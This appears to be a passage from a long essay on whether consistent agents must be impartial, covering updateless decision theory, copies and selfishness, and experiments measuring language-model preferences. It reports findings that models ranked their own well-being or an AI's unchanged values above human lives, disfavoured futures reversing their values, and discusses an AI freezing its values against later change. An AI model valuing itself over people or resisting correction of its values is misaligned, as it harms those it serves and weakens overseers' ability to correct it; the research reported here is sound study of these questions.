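Tom's mother is less likely than Vera to disagree with a copy of herself. If the clinic copied only her, both women would remember raising Tom and both would swim to him. They would disagree only if the clinic also copied Tom and gave each woman one of the boys.

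### A coin that has already landed

Dai calls the first and third designs reflectively inconsistent because both refuse to pay in a problem called counterfactual mugging. In this problem, an honest stranger who is extremely good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. He explains these rules, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

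Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for someone who refuses. Anyone who wanted money would therefore choose in advance to be a payer, and would spend up to $4,950 to become one. But after the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100.

Another commenter uses a simplified version of AIXI to explain why an agent of the first design refuses. The agent starts with a probability of ½ for each of two worlds, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. When it hears "tails", it gives the second world a probability of 1, and in that world it does better by keeping its money. The simplification matters because the full AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate. No computer could simulate AIXI itself, so none of those worlds can contain it. An agent of the third design refuses because,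 once it has seen tails, it no longer cares about anyone who saw heads, including the version of itself that would have received $10,000.

The second design pays if the agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai devised. Such an agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and it picks the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs. In symbols, it chooses the policy π with the largest value of

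Σ P(w)·U(w, π),

where w runs over the possible worlds, P(w) is the probability the agent gave to w before it observed anything, and U(w, π) is the utility of w if the agent follows π there. U takes a whole world as its input, so there is nowhere in it to put the word "I". If Vera's U is the wealth of the woman born in Ghent, the policy of paying scores 4,950 and the policy of refusing scores 0. She pays, because seeing tails changes neither P nor U.

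But counterfactual mugging is a poor test of selfishness, because an impartial agent can fail it too. Before the toss, a donor who gives all her money to the world's poorest people wants, for their sake, to be someone who would pay. If she then updates on tails in the usual way, she concludes that the $100 will do more good in their hands than in the stranger's, and she refuses. A commenter on Dai's later post makes the same point, that an agent that updates is not reflectively consistent even if its values contain no indexicals.

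Counterfactual mugging therefore tests whether an agent gives weight to possibilities it has since ruled out. An agent may or may not do this, regardless of whom it cares about. The copying case instead tests whether two copies want the same outcome. The donor's copies do, because neither minds which of them has the money as long as it reaches the poor.

### What counts as selfish when there are copies

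Stuart Armstrong's work on anthropic problems, in which agents reason from the fact that they exist, shows how hard it is even to say what a selfish agent wants. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) considers a machine that tosses a fair coin, then creates one person if it lands heads or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Nobody tells them the result. Each person may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

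Philosophers disagree about what probability these people should give to tails. Armstrong sets that question aside and asks how much an agent with given values should pay. He calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and either is equally likely to be the one created on heads. The table gives Sleeping Beauty's utilities if everyone pays £x:

| | Probability | Cares about everyone's total | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
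|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she should pay | | £2/3 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

When Beauty and Snow White both exist, the physically selfish Beauty and the psychologically selfish Beauty both ignore Snow White. When only Snow White exists, the physically selfish Beauty has no stake in that world because her body isn't there, but the psychologically selfish Beauty does because Snow White has exactly her mind. Knowing that Beauty cares only about herself therefore doesn't determine what she should pay.

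Armstrong concludes in a footnote that selfishness is not a stable concept, because selfish agents who could change their definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

Either kind of Beauty can be consistent if her concern stays fixed. If it shrinks, as in Dai's third design, she can be made to lose money however the coin landed. Suppose Sleeping Beauty is psychologically selfish until she learns her name, and then stops caring about the world where only Snow White exists. Before she knows her name, a dealer offers her 55p for a coupon that commits her to paying him £1 if the coin landed tails. The coupon is worth 50p to her, so she sells it. He then tells her that she is Sleeping Beauty and offers to sell it back for 60p. It is now worth about 67p to her, so she buys it and ends up 5p poorer.

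Foresight doesn't help her, just as it didn't help Leo. She knows she will buy a coupon at 60p whatever happens. By her earlier values, buying it without first selling one would lose her 10p on average, so she sells one first and loses only 5p.

Armstrong proposes that agents who are not identical look for "self-confirming linkings". A linking restricts the combinations of choices two agents might make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. "We will both choose the same" is self-confirming for the two Veras. If they believe it, each compares 2 units with 1 and gives. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming, because two identical women who believed it would still choose alike.

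Armstrong also imagines a magical brand that forces everyone who wears it to cooperate with everyone else who does. An agent who considers only what its own choice causes would refuse to wear the brand. But if the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want all of them to wear it. Vera is such an ancestor the evening before, and a binding promise could serve the same purpose as the brand. Armstrong claims only that following his theory brings certain gains, not that rationality requires it. He adds that different agents would also need to agree on how to divide what they gain, which brings back the parents' bargaining problem.

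### The copy who promised nothing

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai's list of open problems, begins with indexical values. Dai says that they are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT deals with them only by assuming that the agent has none. Yet humans do seem to have indexical values, and Dai says he doesn't know of a definitive solution. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a 2014 forum post, illustrates the difficulty with a benevolent creator who programs a coupon price into the people a machine will make. If those people all want the greatest total, the creator can adopt their goal and choose £2/3. If they are selfish, their goals conflict, so the creator has no single goal to adopt.

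Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, replied that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies. She thinks failing to do so is irrational, just as it is irrational to discount the future in a way that makes your plans conflict over time. Humans may have such conflicts, but she expects rational agents to resolve them by negotiating among their selves until they act as one coherent agent. In her theory, an agent can care only about its own observations, but if several copies of it exist at once, they all value one another equally.

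Dai found Kosoy's approach interesting but wasn't persuaded that it had solved the problem. Kosoy points out a difficulty in applying it to humans. One way to fit human values into the theory would be to accept that only the best-off of a person's copies matter. She dislikes this idea but hasn't ruled it out.

Kosoy's reply is convincing about Vera the evening before, when she would gain by committing herself, but less so about a woman who wakes up in the red room having made no commitment. That woman can agree that Vera should have had the operation and still take the 1 unit, because giving it up would now benefit only somebody else.

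In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends this kind of choice, drawing on Hedden's view that a person's past and future selves are like other people. If Vera can bind her copies, she should. But if she only intends them to give, her intention doesn't oblige them to, any more than her endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. When the outcome is bad by her standards, DiGiovanni blames the earlier self for failing to bind the later one.

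He applies this to a case from Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him when you arrive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that in the desert you would gladly attach a bomb to your arm, set to go off if you didn't pay, and asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni replies that this is like asking why your mother, on finding you safe in the city, shouldn't burn $5 because the driver demands it. She values your life as much as you do and is glad you survived, but burning the money now wouldn't help you survive.

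Kosoy and DiGiovanni agree that Vera should bind her copies if she can, so both would expect an agent with full control over its own values to give up purely indexical selfishness before anyone copied it. They disagree about the narrower question of whether an agent that missed its chance is making a mistake. A human who woke up in the red room could reasonably side with DiGiovanni.

The other question is what kind of agent can trust its successors to keep its values. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this problem concerned agents that had to *prove* their actions would meet some standard, and it ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a system can trust its own proofs. *Understanding Trust* sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT.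 But adopting UDT doesn't determine what an agent values, since its utility function U can be total happiness or a weighted sum such as 10·Tom + Sam + Ruth.

### Freezing values or rewinding them

Suppose Vera has Dai's third design and learns how to edit her own values. She can *freeze* them, which means keeping her present concerns and no longer letting observations change them. Or she can *rewind* them to what they were at some earlier time. The table shows what she would be like in the red room with her values fixed at different points:

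| Values as they stood | Whom she cares about | Would she give up 1 unit so that someone else gets 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Before she had observed anything | Everyone | Yes, for anyone |
| The evening before the copying | Both Veras | Yes, for the Vera in the blue room but not for a stranger |
| After she saw the red walls | The Vera in the red room | No |

Each row describes a reflectively stable agent, but only the first agent is impartial. The last two show named partiality, since a frozen utility function must use a fixed description to specify whom the agent favors.

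Dai expects an AI of the third design to freeze its values, because it judges its options by its current values and a successor with a permanent copy of those values will serve them best. If Vera froze hers the evening before, her copies would help each other and ignore everyone else. If she waited until she had seen the red walls, she would permanently care about only one woman. Rewinding would then look like a loss to her, since she would give up pleasure for people she no longer cares about.

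Freezing also does not undo changes that have already happened. If an agent freezes its values just after hearing that the mugger's coin landed tails, it still keeps its $100, because it has already stopped caring about the version of itself that saw heads. It will pay in later muggings, because it still cares about what happens under both outcomes of those coin tosses.

A human might choose differently. Dai suggests that a person could look back and decide it was a mistake to let observations change her values at all. She might then restore the values she had before the first change, and she would no longer be selfish. This is the most direct argument from self-modification to impartiality, but it has two weaknesses.

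First, the agent ends up impartial only because Dai chose to start it that way. He says he picked this version of the third design for concreteness. A designer could equally build an agent that started by caring about everyone but gave humans ten times the weight of Martians. If that agent rewound its values completely, it would return to that weighting.

The other is that people have no such starting point. A newborn doesn't start out caring about everyone equally and then narrow its concern as it looks around. Some related arguments appeal to what an agent would have committed to before it knew whether it would exist. DiGiovanni similarly objects that nobody was ever in a position to make that commitment.

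An artificial agent could be in something like that position. Another commenter on Dai's 2023 post imagines an agent that has just woken up and has observed nothing, not even its own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, the agent can commit to cooperating with every other agent that ever wakes up in the same situation. Suppose some of these agents will later have the chance to steal $5 from a sleeping one, which would cost the sleeper $50. An agent with an even chance of being the thief or the sleeper expects to lose $22.50 if thieves steal, so it commits not to steal.

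This argument applies to agents with quite different goals as well as to copies. But the commitment covers only agents that can make it, so an infant or an animal is unprotected unless one of those agents happens to care about it. And like Harsanyi's argument from an ignorant chooser, it gives an agent no reason to make the commitment if she already knows what is in her envelope.

Dai doesn't think that decision theory can settle whether a human should freeze or rewind. On the theories he discusses, an AI would judge its decision procedure by using that same procedure. People judge theirs by something else, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and finds mysterious. Until someone explains how that works, we can't use what a person's present values recommend to predict where her reflection will end. She might even neither freeze nor rewind, and keep an inconsistent way of deciding because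 she would find the alternatives too alien. Dai says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw.

Another suggestion in the comments on Dai's 2011 post is that people may not be selfish at all, but act on an unspoken false assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If so, reflection that corrected this assumption would make them impartial without changing what they value, much as Nagel hoped. The commenter doubts that we could determine from the facts alone whether a person is an egoist or an altruist with a false belief, because choosing between the two descriptions is partly a moral judgment. The suggestion also would not explain Tom's mother, who can believe that Sam's fear in the water is exactly as real as Tom's and still swim to Tom.

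## Measured preferences of people and language models: are the consistent ones impartial?

Tom's mother and the harbor master are invented, so we can make their preferences as consistent as we like. Economists have measured how real people divide money, and AI researchers now apply similar methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both groups check whether a set of choices is consistent enough for a utility function to describe, and if it is, they can see whom the function favors.

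### Generosity at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether a concern for altruism or fairness could be part of a well-behaved preference ordering. Some economists have been tempted to call people irrational when they give money away in the laboratory. Andreoni and Miller used a version of the dictator game, in which one person splits money with another who has no say. They varied the price of giving, so a dollar given up might provide the recipient with more than a dollar in one decision and less in the next.

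This example of such a test uses made-up numbers. A subject gets 60 tokens in each of two rounds. In the round where giving is cheap, a token is worth $1 if she keeps it and $2 if she gives it away. In the round where giving is expensive, it is worth $2 if she keeps it and $1 if she gives it away.

Suppose she takes $50 for herself and gives $20 in the cheap round, then takes $20 and gives $50 in the expensive one. In the cheap round, she could have had the second outcome by keeping 20 tokens and giving 25, with 15 tokens to spare. In the expensive round, she could likewise have had the first outcome with 15 tokens to spare. Each time she turned down the other outcome plus some extra money, so no utility function that rises with both people's earnings fits both choices.

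The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules this out. Someone who chooses X when she could have had Y reveals that she likes X at least as much as Y, and such comparisons can form a chain. If a chain leads from X to Y, she must not choose Y when X costs less than her budget.

Very different people can pass:

| Subject | Cheap round | Expensive round |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $60 for herself, $0 for the other | $120 for herself, $0 for the other |
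| Equalizes | $40 each | $40 each |
| Maximizes the total | $0 for herself, $120 for the other | $120 for herself, $0 for the other |

The subject who equalizes and the one who maximizes the total are both impartial, because neither would mind swapping amounts with the recipient. The subject who keeps everything is partial to herself. In the expensive round she makes the same choice as the subject who maximizes the total, so an observer needs to see both rounds to tell the two apart.

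People can be as consistent in giving as in buying ordinary goods. Andreoni and Miller found that over 98 percent of their subjects made consistent choices. In *Giving according to GARP*, her review of the experiment, Eckel (2021) adds that people's transfers responded to the price of giving and the size of the endowment much as their purchases do.

Selfish choices can also be consistent. Many people keep everything in dictator games, and they can't all have been among the fewer than 2 percent of subjects who failed the consistency test. Since nearly everyone passed, the test could hardly have separated generous subjects from selfish ones. A person who makes only a few choices also has few chances to contradict herself. Later experimenters used a graphical interface to collect many more choices from each subject.

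These games compare a person's own earnings with another subject's, so they don't test choices like one between one's own child and two strangers. They also record only what people chose at the time, and a consistent egoist might give more after thinking about Nagel's argument.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected preferences from 23 language models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In one pair, either someone saves OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from deletion or "you" save a child from terminal illness. The full list had 500 outcomes, including a free kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. Here, a model "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it picks that outcome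 more often.

Mazeika and colleagues asked most questions ten times and put the options in both orders, because some models lean toward one letter when they have no firm preference. OpenAI's GPT-4o leaned toward "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time across the two orders, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

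To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of ½, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the values that best match all the answers.

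The fit improved with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured by a model's score on a test of general knowledge. They also drew sets of three outcomes at random and looked for cycles like the job candidate's. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets produced a cycle. A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic.

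Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles by their expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. All of this is evidence about coherence, but we have to look at the utilities themselves to learn about partiality.

### Ten lives for one

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare different numbers of lives from different countries. For each country they fitted a curve

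U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. Two curves then give an exchange rate. The values here are made up, but they produce a rate like one that Mazeika and colleagues report:

- Japan: U(N) = 0.5 ln N + 1.15
- United States: U(N) = 0.5 ln N

One Japanese life has a utility of 1.15, because ln 1 is 0. To find the equivalent number of American lives, we solve 0.5 ln N = 1.15, which gives ln N = 2.3, so N is about 10. Since both curves have the same slope a, the rate stays at ten to one for any quantity, and 100 Japanese lives are worth about 1,000 American ones. If Japan's slope were 0.6 instead, one Japanese life would still be worth about 10 American lives, but 100 would be worth about 2,500. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate for each pair of countries.

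Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AI systems above that of certain humans. They note that the same model may answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's when asked directly.

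If these rates describe GPT-4o correctly, its choices are both partial and fairly consistent. One such real example is enough to show that coherence at a given moment doesn't require impartiality, which already followed from the algebra with Tom's mother.

The preference for Japanese lives is a named partiality, since it picks out a country without using "my". GPT-4o has no nationality, so it resembles the Martian who favors humans. Its preference for its own well-being is harder to classify, because it might favor GPT-4o by name or whichever system is answering. Experimenters can distinguish these only by also asking other models how they value GPT-4o's well-being.

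An exchange rate of ten to one is not the same as a weight of ten in Harsanyi's sum, because the logarithmic curve flattens as the numbers grow. On any rising logarithmic curve, saving ten people for certain is as good as a coin toss between saving one and saving a hundred, since ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100.

Suppose a hundred people from one country are in danger and a lottery decides who gets the places. Each person has a 10% chance of survival under the sure option and a 50.5% chance under the coin toss. The toss gives everyone better prospects, so the harbor master would choose it even if her daughter were among the hundred. An agent that maximized the expected value of the curve would be indifferent. It would satisfy all four axioms and treat the hundred people alike, but violate the Pareto condition. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve to choices between stated numbers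 of lives, so GPT-4o might not gamble this way. But the example shows why we can't treat the fitted rates as fixed weights on people.

### Later payments and later values

A model whose preferences rarely form cycles can still be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues also gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of one to sixty months. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, it gives money a year away half the weight of money now.

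GPT-4o's discounting closely followed a hyperbolic curve, the shape of Leo's A/(1 + D), and fitted Nora's exponential curve poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues find this significant because hyperbolic discounting leaves considerable weight on the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also let the masseur take a minute from Leo. A model that used the same curve a year later would reverse some of its earlier choices, although the experiment did not test this because it always offered the $1,000 immediately.

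The larger models looked more coherent when Mazeika and colleagues had them compare outcomes at one time, but more like Leo when they compared payments at different times. Whether coherence appears to grow with scale therefore depends on which kind of coherence is measured.

Another experiment comes closer to testing reflective stability. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked in one order and described a future in which it ranked them the other way. They then measured how the model ranked that future against other outcomes. Larger models tended to give lower rankings to futures that would reverse their strongest preferences.

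An agent with any stable utility function would tend to answer like this, whether it valued everyone equally or valued Japanese lives at ten times American ones. The models also only ranked short descriptions and had no chance to examine and rewrite their values. Mazeika and colleagues add that the results do not show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

Larger models also agreed with one another more, as we would expect if coherence pushed every agent toward the same impartial values. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is that developers train large models on much the same text. If that text favors some people over others, models can converge on the same partial values.

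### When the better option loses

A computer can find a best-fitting utility function for almost any set of answers, so a good fit on a fixed list of options may be weak evidence about new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore changed the options. Their test uses an idea they credit to Caspar Hare. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

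They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a set of seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best. For an outcome about a recession, the versions might run from a deep slump to a mild one. After checking the order with human reviewers and another language model, they kept 100 of these sets. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times.

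For each ladder and unrelated outcome, this gives seven win rates. A model passes if the rate never falls as the version improves. A run of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but if the fifth rate is 48%, the model fails. Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, some of which let the model write out its reasoning before answering. On average the models passed 59.5% of the time, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The table shows the six models that they tested both ways:

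| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The first three rows show one model family in order of size, and the middle model does best in both columns. Reasoning helped five of the six models and made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with scale, but they caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because companies often train small models to imitate larger ones.

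The test is strict because each win rate rests on 20 answers. One different answer moves the rate by five percentage points and can turn a pass into a failure. The curves mostly rose, and the best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation on average. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently tell which version was better, but their choices often didn't follow that order when they compared each version with something else.

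The test is also lenient toward a model that picks the ladder outcome every time, because its curve is flat and passes by never falling. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curve was notably flat, so part of that score may come from choices that were too lopsided for the improvements to change.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid strike usually differ greatly in value. Neighboring versions on a ladder are close in value, so a small shift in preferences could change their order without producing many cycles among the random triples.

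Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on the four ladders about life and species and 39% on the three about personal freedom. Each group is small, so these figures depend heavily on a few outcomes.

The ladders test coherence. The versions on each ladder differ in how good or bad something is, so a model can pass without treating people alike. A model that gave Japanese lives ten times the weight of other lives could pass every ladder, and an impartial model could fail them.

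### The same lives in a school essay

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between the same pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models got only the question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each compared every pair from a list of 50 outcomes.

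The broad ranking hardly changed between tasks. The rankings from any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Models ranked saving lives above getting money, and getting money above owing it, whatever they were writing. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest Llama was the least, which is not what we would expect if more capable models simply had firmer values.

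Exchange rates varied more between tasks. Trhlik and colleagues define a rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set at zero. If averting a death has a utility of 3 in one region and 2 in another, the rate is 1.5. Unlike the rates from the logarithmic curves, this ratio doesn't measure how many lives the model would trade. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, so a rate of 1.5 in one task could be about 3.7 in another. The rates for some pairs varied far more, partly because a ratio can become very large when one of the utilities is close to zero. For human life compared with large sums of money, the rate still varied by a factor of almost two.

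Claude Sonnet 4.6, when writing a school essay, ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions, which included a neutral question. A researcher who had used only the school essay would have reported that the model puts an AI's values above a human life in most regions, the opposite of what the neutral question showed.

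A trader who could switch the model from one task to another between offers could exploit it much as the masseur exploited Leo, because the model ranks outcomes differently in each task. One could defend the model as consistent by treating an outcome in a school essay as different from the same outcome in a video script. That defense is weak for an agent that cares about people, because preventing a death does the person the same good whichever text the model is writing.

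A better defense is that the model isn't stating its own values in every task. A novelist can write a selfish character's lines without becoming selfish, and a model may be predicting how a Reddit user would answer. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers its user expects.

The changing order of the regions is also ambiguous, because it can be a sign of either weak partiality or incoherence. A perfectly impartial model would be indifferent between averting a death in one region and averting one in another, so chance alone would reorder the regions every time. Chance doesn't explain everything, because 24% of the comparisons in the human-life category shifted significantly. But we need to know the size of the gaps between regions to tell weak partiality from incoherence.

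Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on traits such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. Switching tasks changed the answers significantly in 37% of comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, rewording the question changed them significantly in 10%, and changing the randomness setting in 5%. Relative to their own averages, all five models leaned more toward poorer countries in the video script and more toward richer ones in the neutral condition. These are biases of a sort, but a model can rate Brazil as having better vibes than Canada and still give Brazilians and Canadians equal weight in an emergency.

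### Even-handed in questionnaires and selfish in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured impartiality more directly. They describe a model's preferences with the utility function

U = (1/B) { θ<sub>m</sub>[(1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)X + θ<sub>a</sub>Y] − θ<sub>eq</sub>|X − Y| + θ<sub>env</sub>E }.

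Here X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, E is an environmental outcome, and B is a constant that sets the scale. The parameter θ<sub>a</sub> divides the weight on money between the two players, and the other symbols are weights on money, inequality and the environment. If θ<sub>a</sub> is ½, swapping X and Y leaves U unchanged, so the model is impartial between itself and its partner. If θ<sub>a</sub> is 0, the partner's earnings affect U only by changing the gap between X and Y.

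Abels and colleagues estimated these weights for three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in two settings. The first consisted of fifteen tasks, mostly adapted from experiments with people, in which the model made one-off choices about money and environmental causes. The second consisted of three games of up to five rounds, played with a partner whose moves followed a fixed rule that the model knew. Depending on the game, the two players paid into a common fund, paid to avert a possible loss, or drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

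A player might keep its tokens out of selfishness or because it hasn't thought ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the model's mistakes along with its preferences. Their choice rule makes better actions more likely but not certain. It also allows for the model choosing at random, looking only one round ahead, discounting later rounds, or tending to repeat or avoid its last move.

When they weren't told what to value, all three models had a θ<sub>a</sub> of about ½ in the choice tasks and close to 0 in every game. They also gave the environment less weight in the games, and the size of the gap between the players hardly mattered in either setting.

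Suppose each token a player pays into the common fund returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. Paying in one token then leaves the player 0.6 tokens worse off and the partner 0.8 better off. Leaving inequality and the environment aside, paying in is worthwhile if −0.6(1 − θ<sub>a</sub>) + 0.8θ<sub>a</sub> is above zero, that is, if θ<sub>a</sub> is more than about 0.43. A player with the weights from the choice tasks would pay in every token, while one with the weights from the games would pay in none.

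Poor planning can't be the whole explanation. In the last round of a game there is nothing left to plan for, but the models still earned more for themselves than their answers in the choice tasks predicted. Abels and colleagues warn that fitting preferences and mistakes together doesn't guarantee separating them correctly. They also described each game in only one way. A model may treat a game as a task to score well on, just as a generous person may play Monopoly ruthlessly.

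Abels and colleagues found that three models acted impartially in the choice tasks but selfishly in the games, where their behavior was similar from game to game. A utility function can fit each setting fairly well, but we can't predict from either fit which weights a model would use in other settings.

### Are more consistent agents more impartial?

An experimenter could test this directly by scoring many people or models for consistency, scoring them separately for how equally they weigh different individuals, and checking whether the two scores rise together. The giving experiment is poorly suited to this because almost everyone passed the consistency test. Language models differ much more in consistency, but a link between their two scores would be hard to interpret. Companies train models both to be capable and to avoid favoring one group over another, so a model could improve in both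 respects without one causing the other.

Changing a model's values and seeing what happens to its consistency would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each option about as often as the members of a simulated citizens' assembly did. After training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%. It named its own highest-utility option on 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%, so its tendency to act on its values fell somewhat. But the assembly's values were not especially impartial, so the experiment doesn't compare partial values with impartial ones.

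Abels and colleagues come closer, because they also instructed their models to adopt particular priorities. Some instructions called for a θ<sub>a</sub> of 0, meaning that only the model's own earnings should count, and others for a θ<sub>a</sub> of 1, meaning that only the partner's should. If something about making consistent choices pulled a model toward equal weights, both groups should have drifted toward ½. They hardly did:

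| Instructed θ<sub>a</sub> | Average estimate in the games | Average estimate in the choice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only own earnings) | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| 1 (only the partner's earnings) | 0.929 | 0.958 |

The small gaps between instruction and estimate could easily come from errors in play or in the fitting. On this evidence, a model can follow selfish priorities about as faithfully as selfless ones. But the model was following instructions for only five rounds and had no opportunity to revise them, so we learn little about whether an egoist that could rewrite its own values would remain one.

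## Would care for humans in particular survive reflection?

It is equally uncertain whether an agent that favored humans would still favor them after reflection. Philosophers have long argued about whether people should keep putting humans first. The question is more urgent for AI researchers, because if a powerful AI had some slight concern for people, our survival might depend on whether it kept that concern.

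### The charge of prejudice

Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism." In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) began with the campaigns of black Americans and other groups for equality. A year later he defined speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favor of one's own species. *Science and Speciesism* reports that he drew on Sidgwick's principle about the point of view of the universe.

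Singer argues that we should give equal consideration to like interests, whoever has them. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet imagines that Hugh, a human, enjoys listening to Chopin exactly as much as Pete, a pig, enjoys wallowing in mud. Singer would weigh the two pleasures equally, while a speciesist would give Hugh's more weight because he is human.

Kagan (2016), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, objects to this argument. As Jaquet reconstructs the objection, "like interests" can mean two things. If it means interests that matter equally to those who have them, most people reject the principle, because they think a guilty prisoner's misery counts for less than an innocent prisoner's and parents may favor their children. If it means interests that are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle is hard to deny, but Singer then has to assume that species is morally irrelevant.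 Jaquet adds that the argument begs the question on either reading, since a speciesist is by definition someone who gives equal interests unequal weight. The harbor master could likewise object that a critic who used anonymity against her was begging the question.

Jaquet thinks speciesism is wrong for a different reason. He argues that we should not give someone's interests less weight because of a merely biological property, such as hair color, that implies nothing about their mind. He counts species membership as such a property because some humans have severe cognitive impairments. Tom's mother can accept this principle. Jaquet points out that it would be wrong to favor a biological child over an adopted one, which suggests that having raised the child is what matters. She raised Tom, so she has more than a biological reason to save him. The Martian who favors humans only because they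 are human has no such reason.

Jaquet's principle may well be right, but it is a moral premise. An agent could care about hair color and still satisfy all four axioms, just as it could if it cared about happiness. A preference is arbitrary if no good reason supports it and incoherent if it conflicts with the agent's other preferences, so the Martian's preference may be arbitrary without being incoherent.

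### Which side are you on?

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that people need any further reason to favor humans. He argues that humans are more important *to us*. Critics often assume that we must also think humans are more important absolutely, but Williams replies that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send as much help as we can without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

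Singer prefers to appeal to capacities such as self-awareness when he explains why killing a person is usually worse than killing another animal. Williams asks why self-awareness should be a good reason when being human is not. One answer is that we value self-awareness, but that doesn't set it apart, because we value being human too. Another answer is that the world is simply better for containing self-aware beings, but this relies on the cosmic point of view again.

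Williams also says that racists and sexists, when challenged, have usually relied on false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who favor humans seldom offer any further justification. Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident of history, because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that an accidental fact about us can still be deep. The attitude's depth explains why it would be hard to give up, but a deep attitude can also be bad. Williams concedes that favoring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference he describes.

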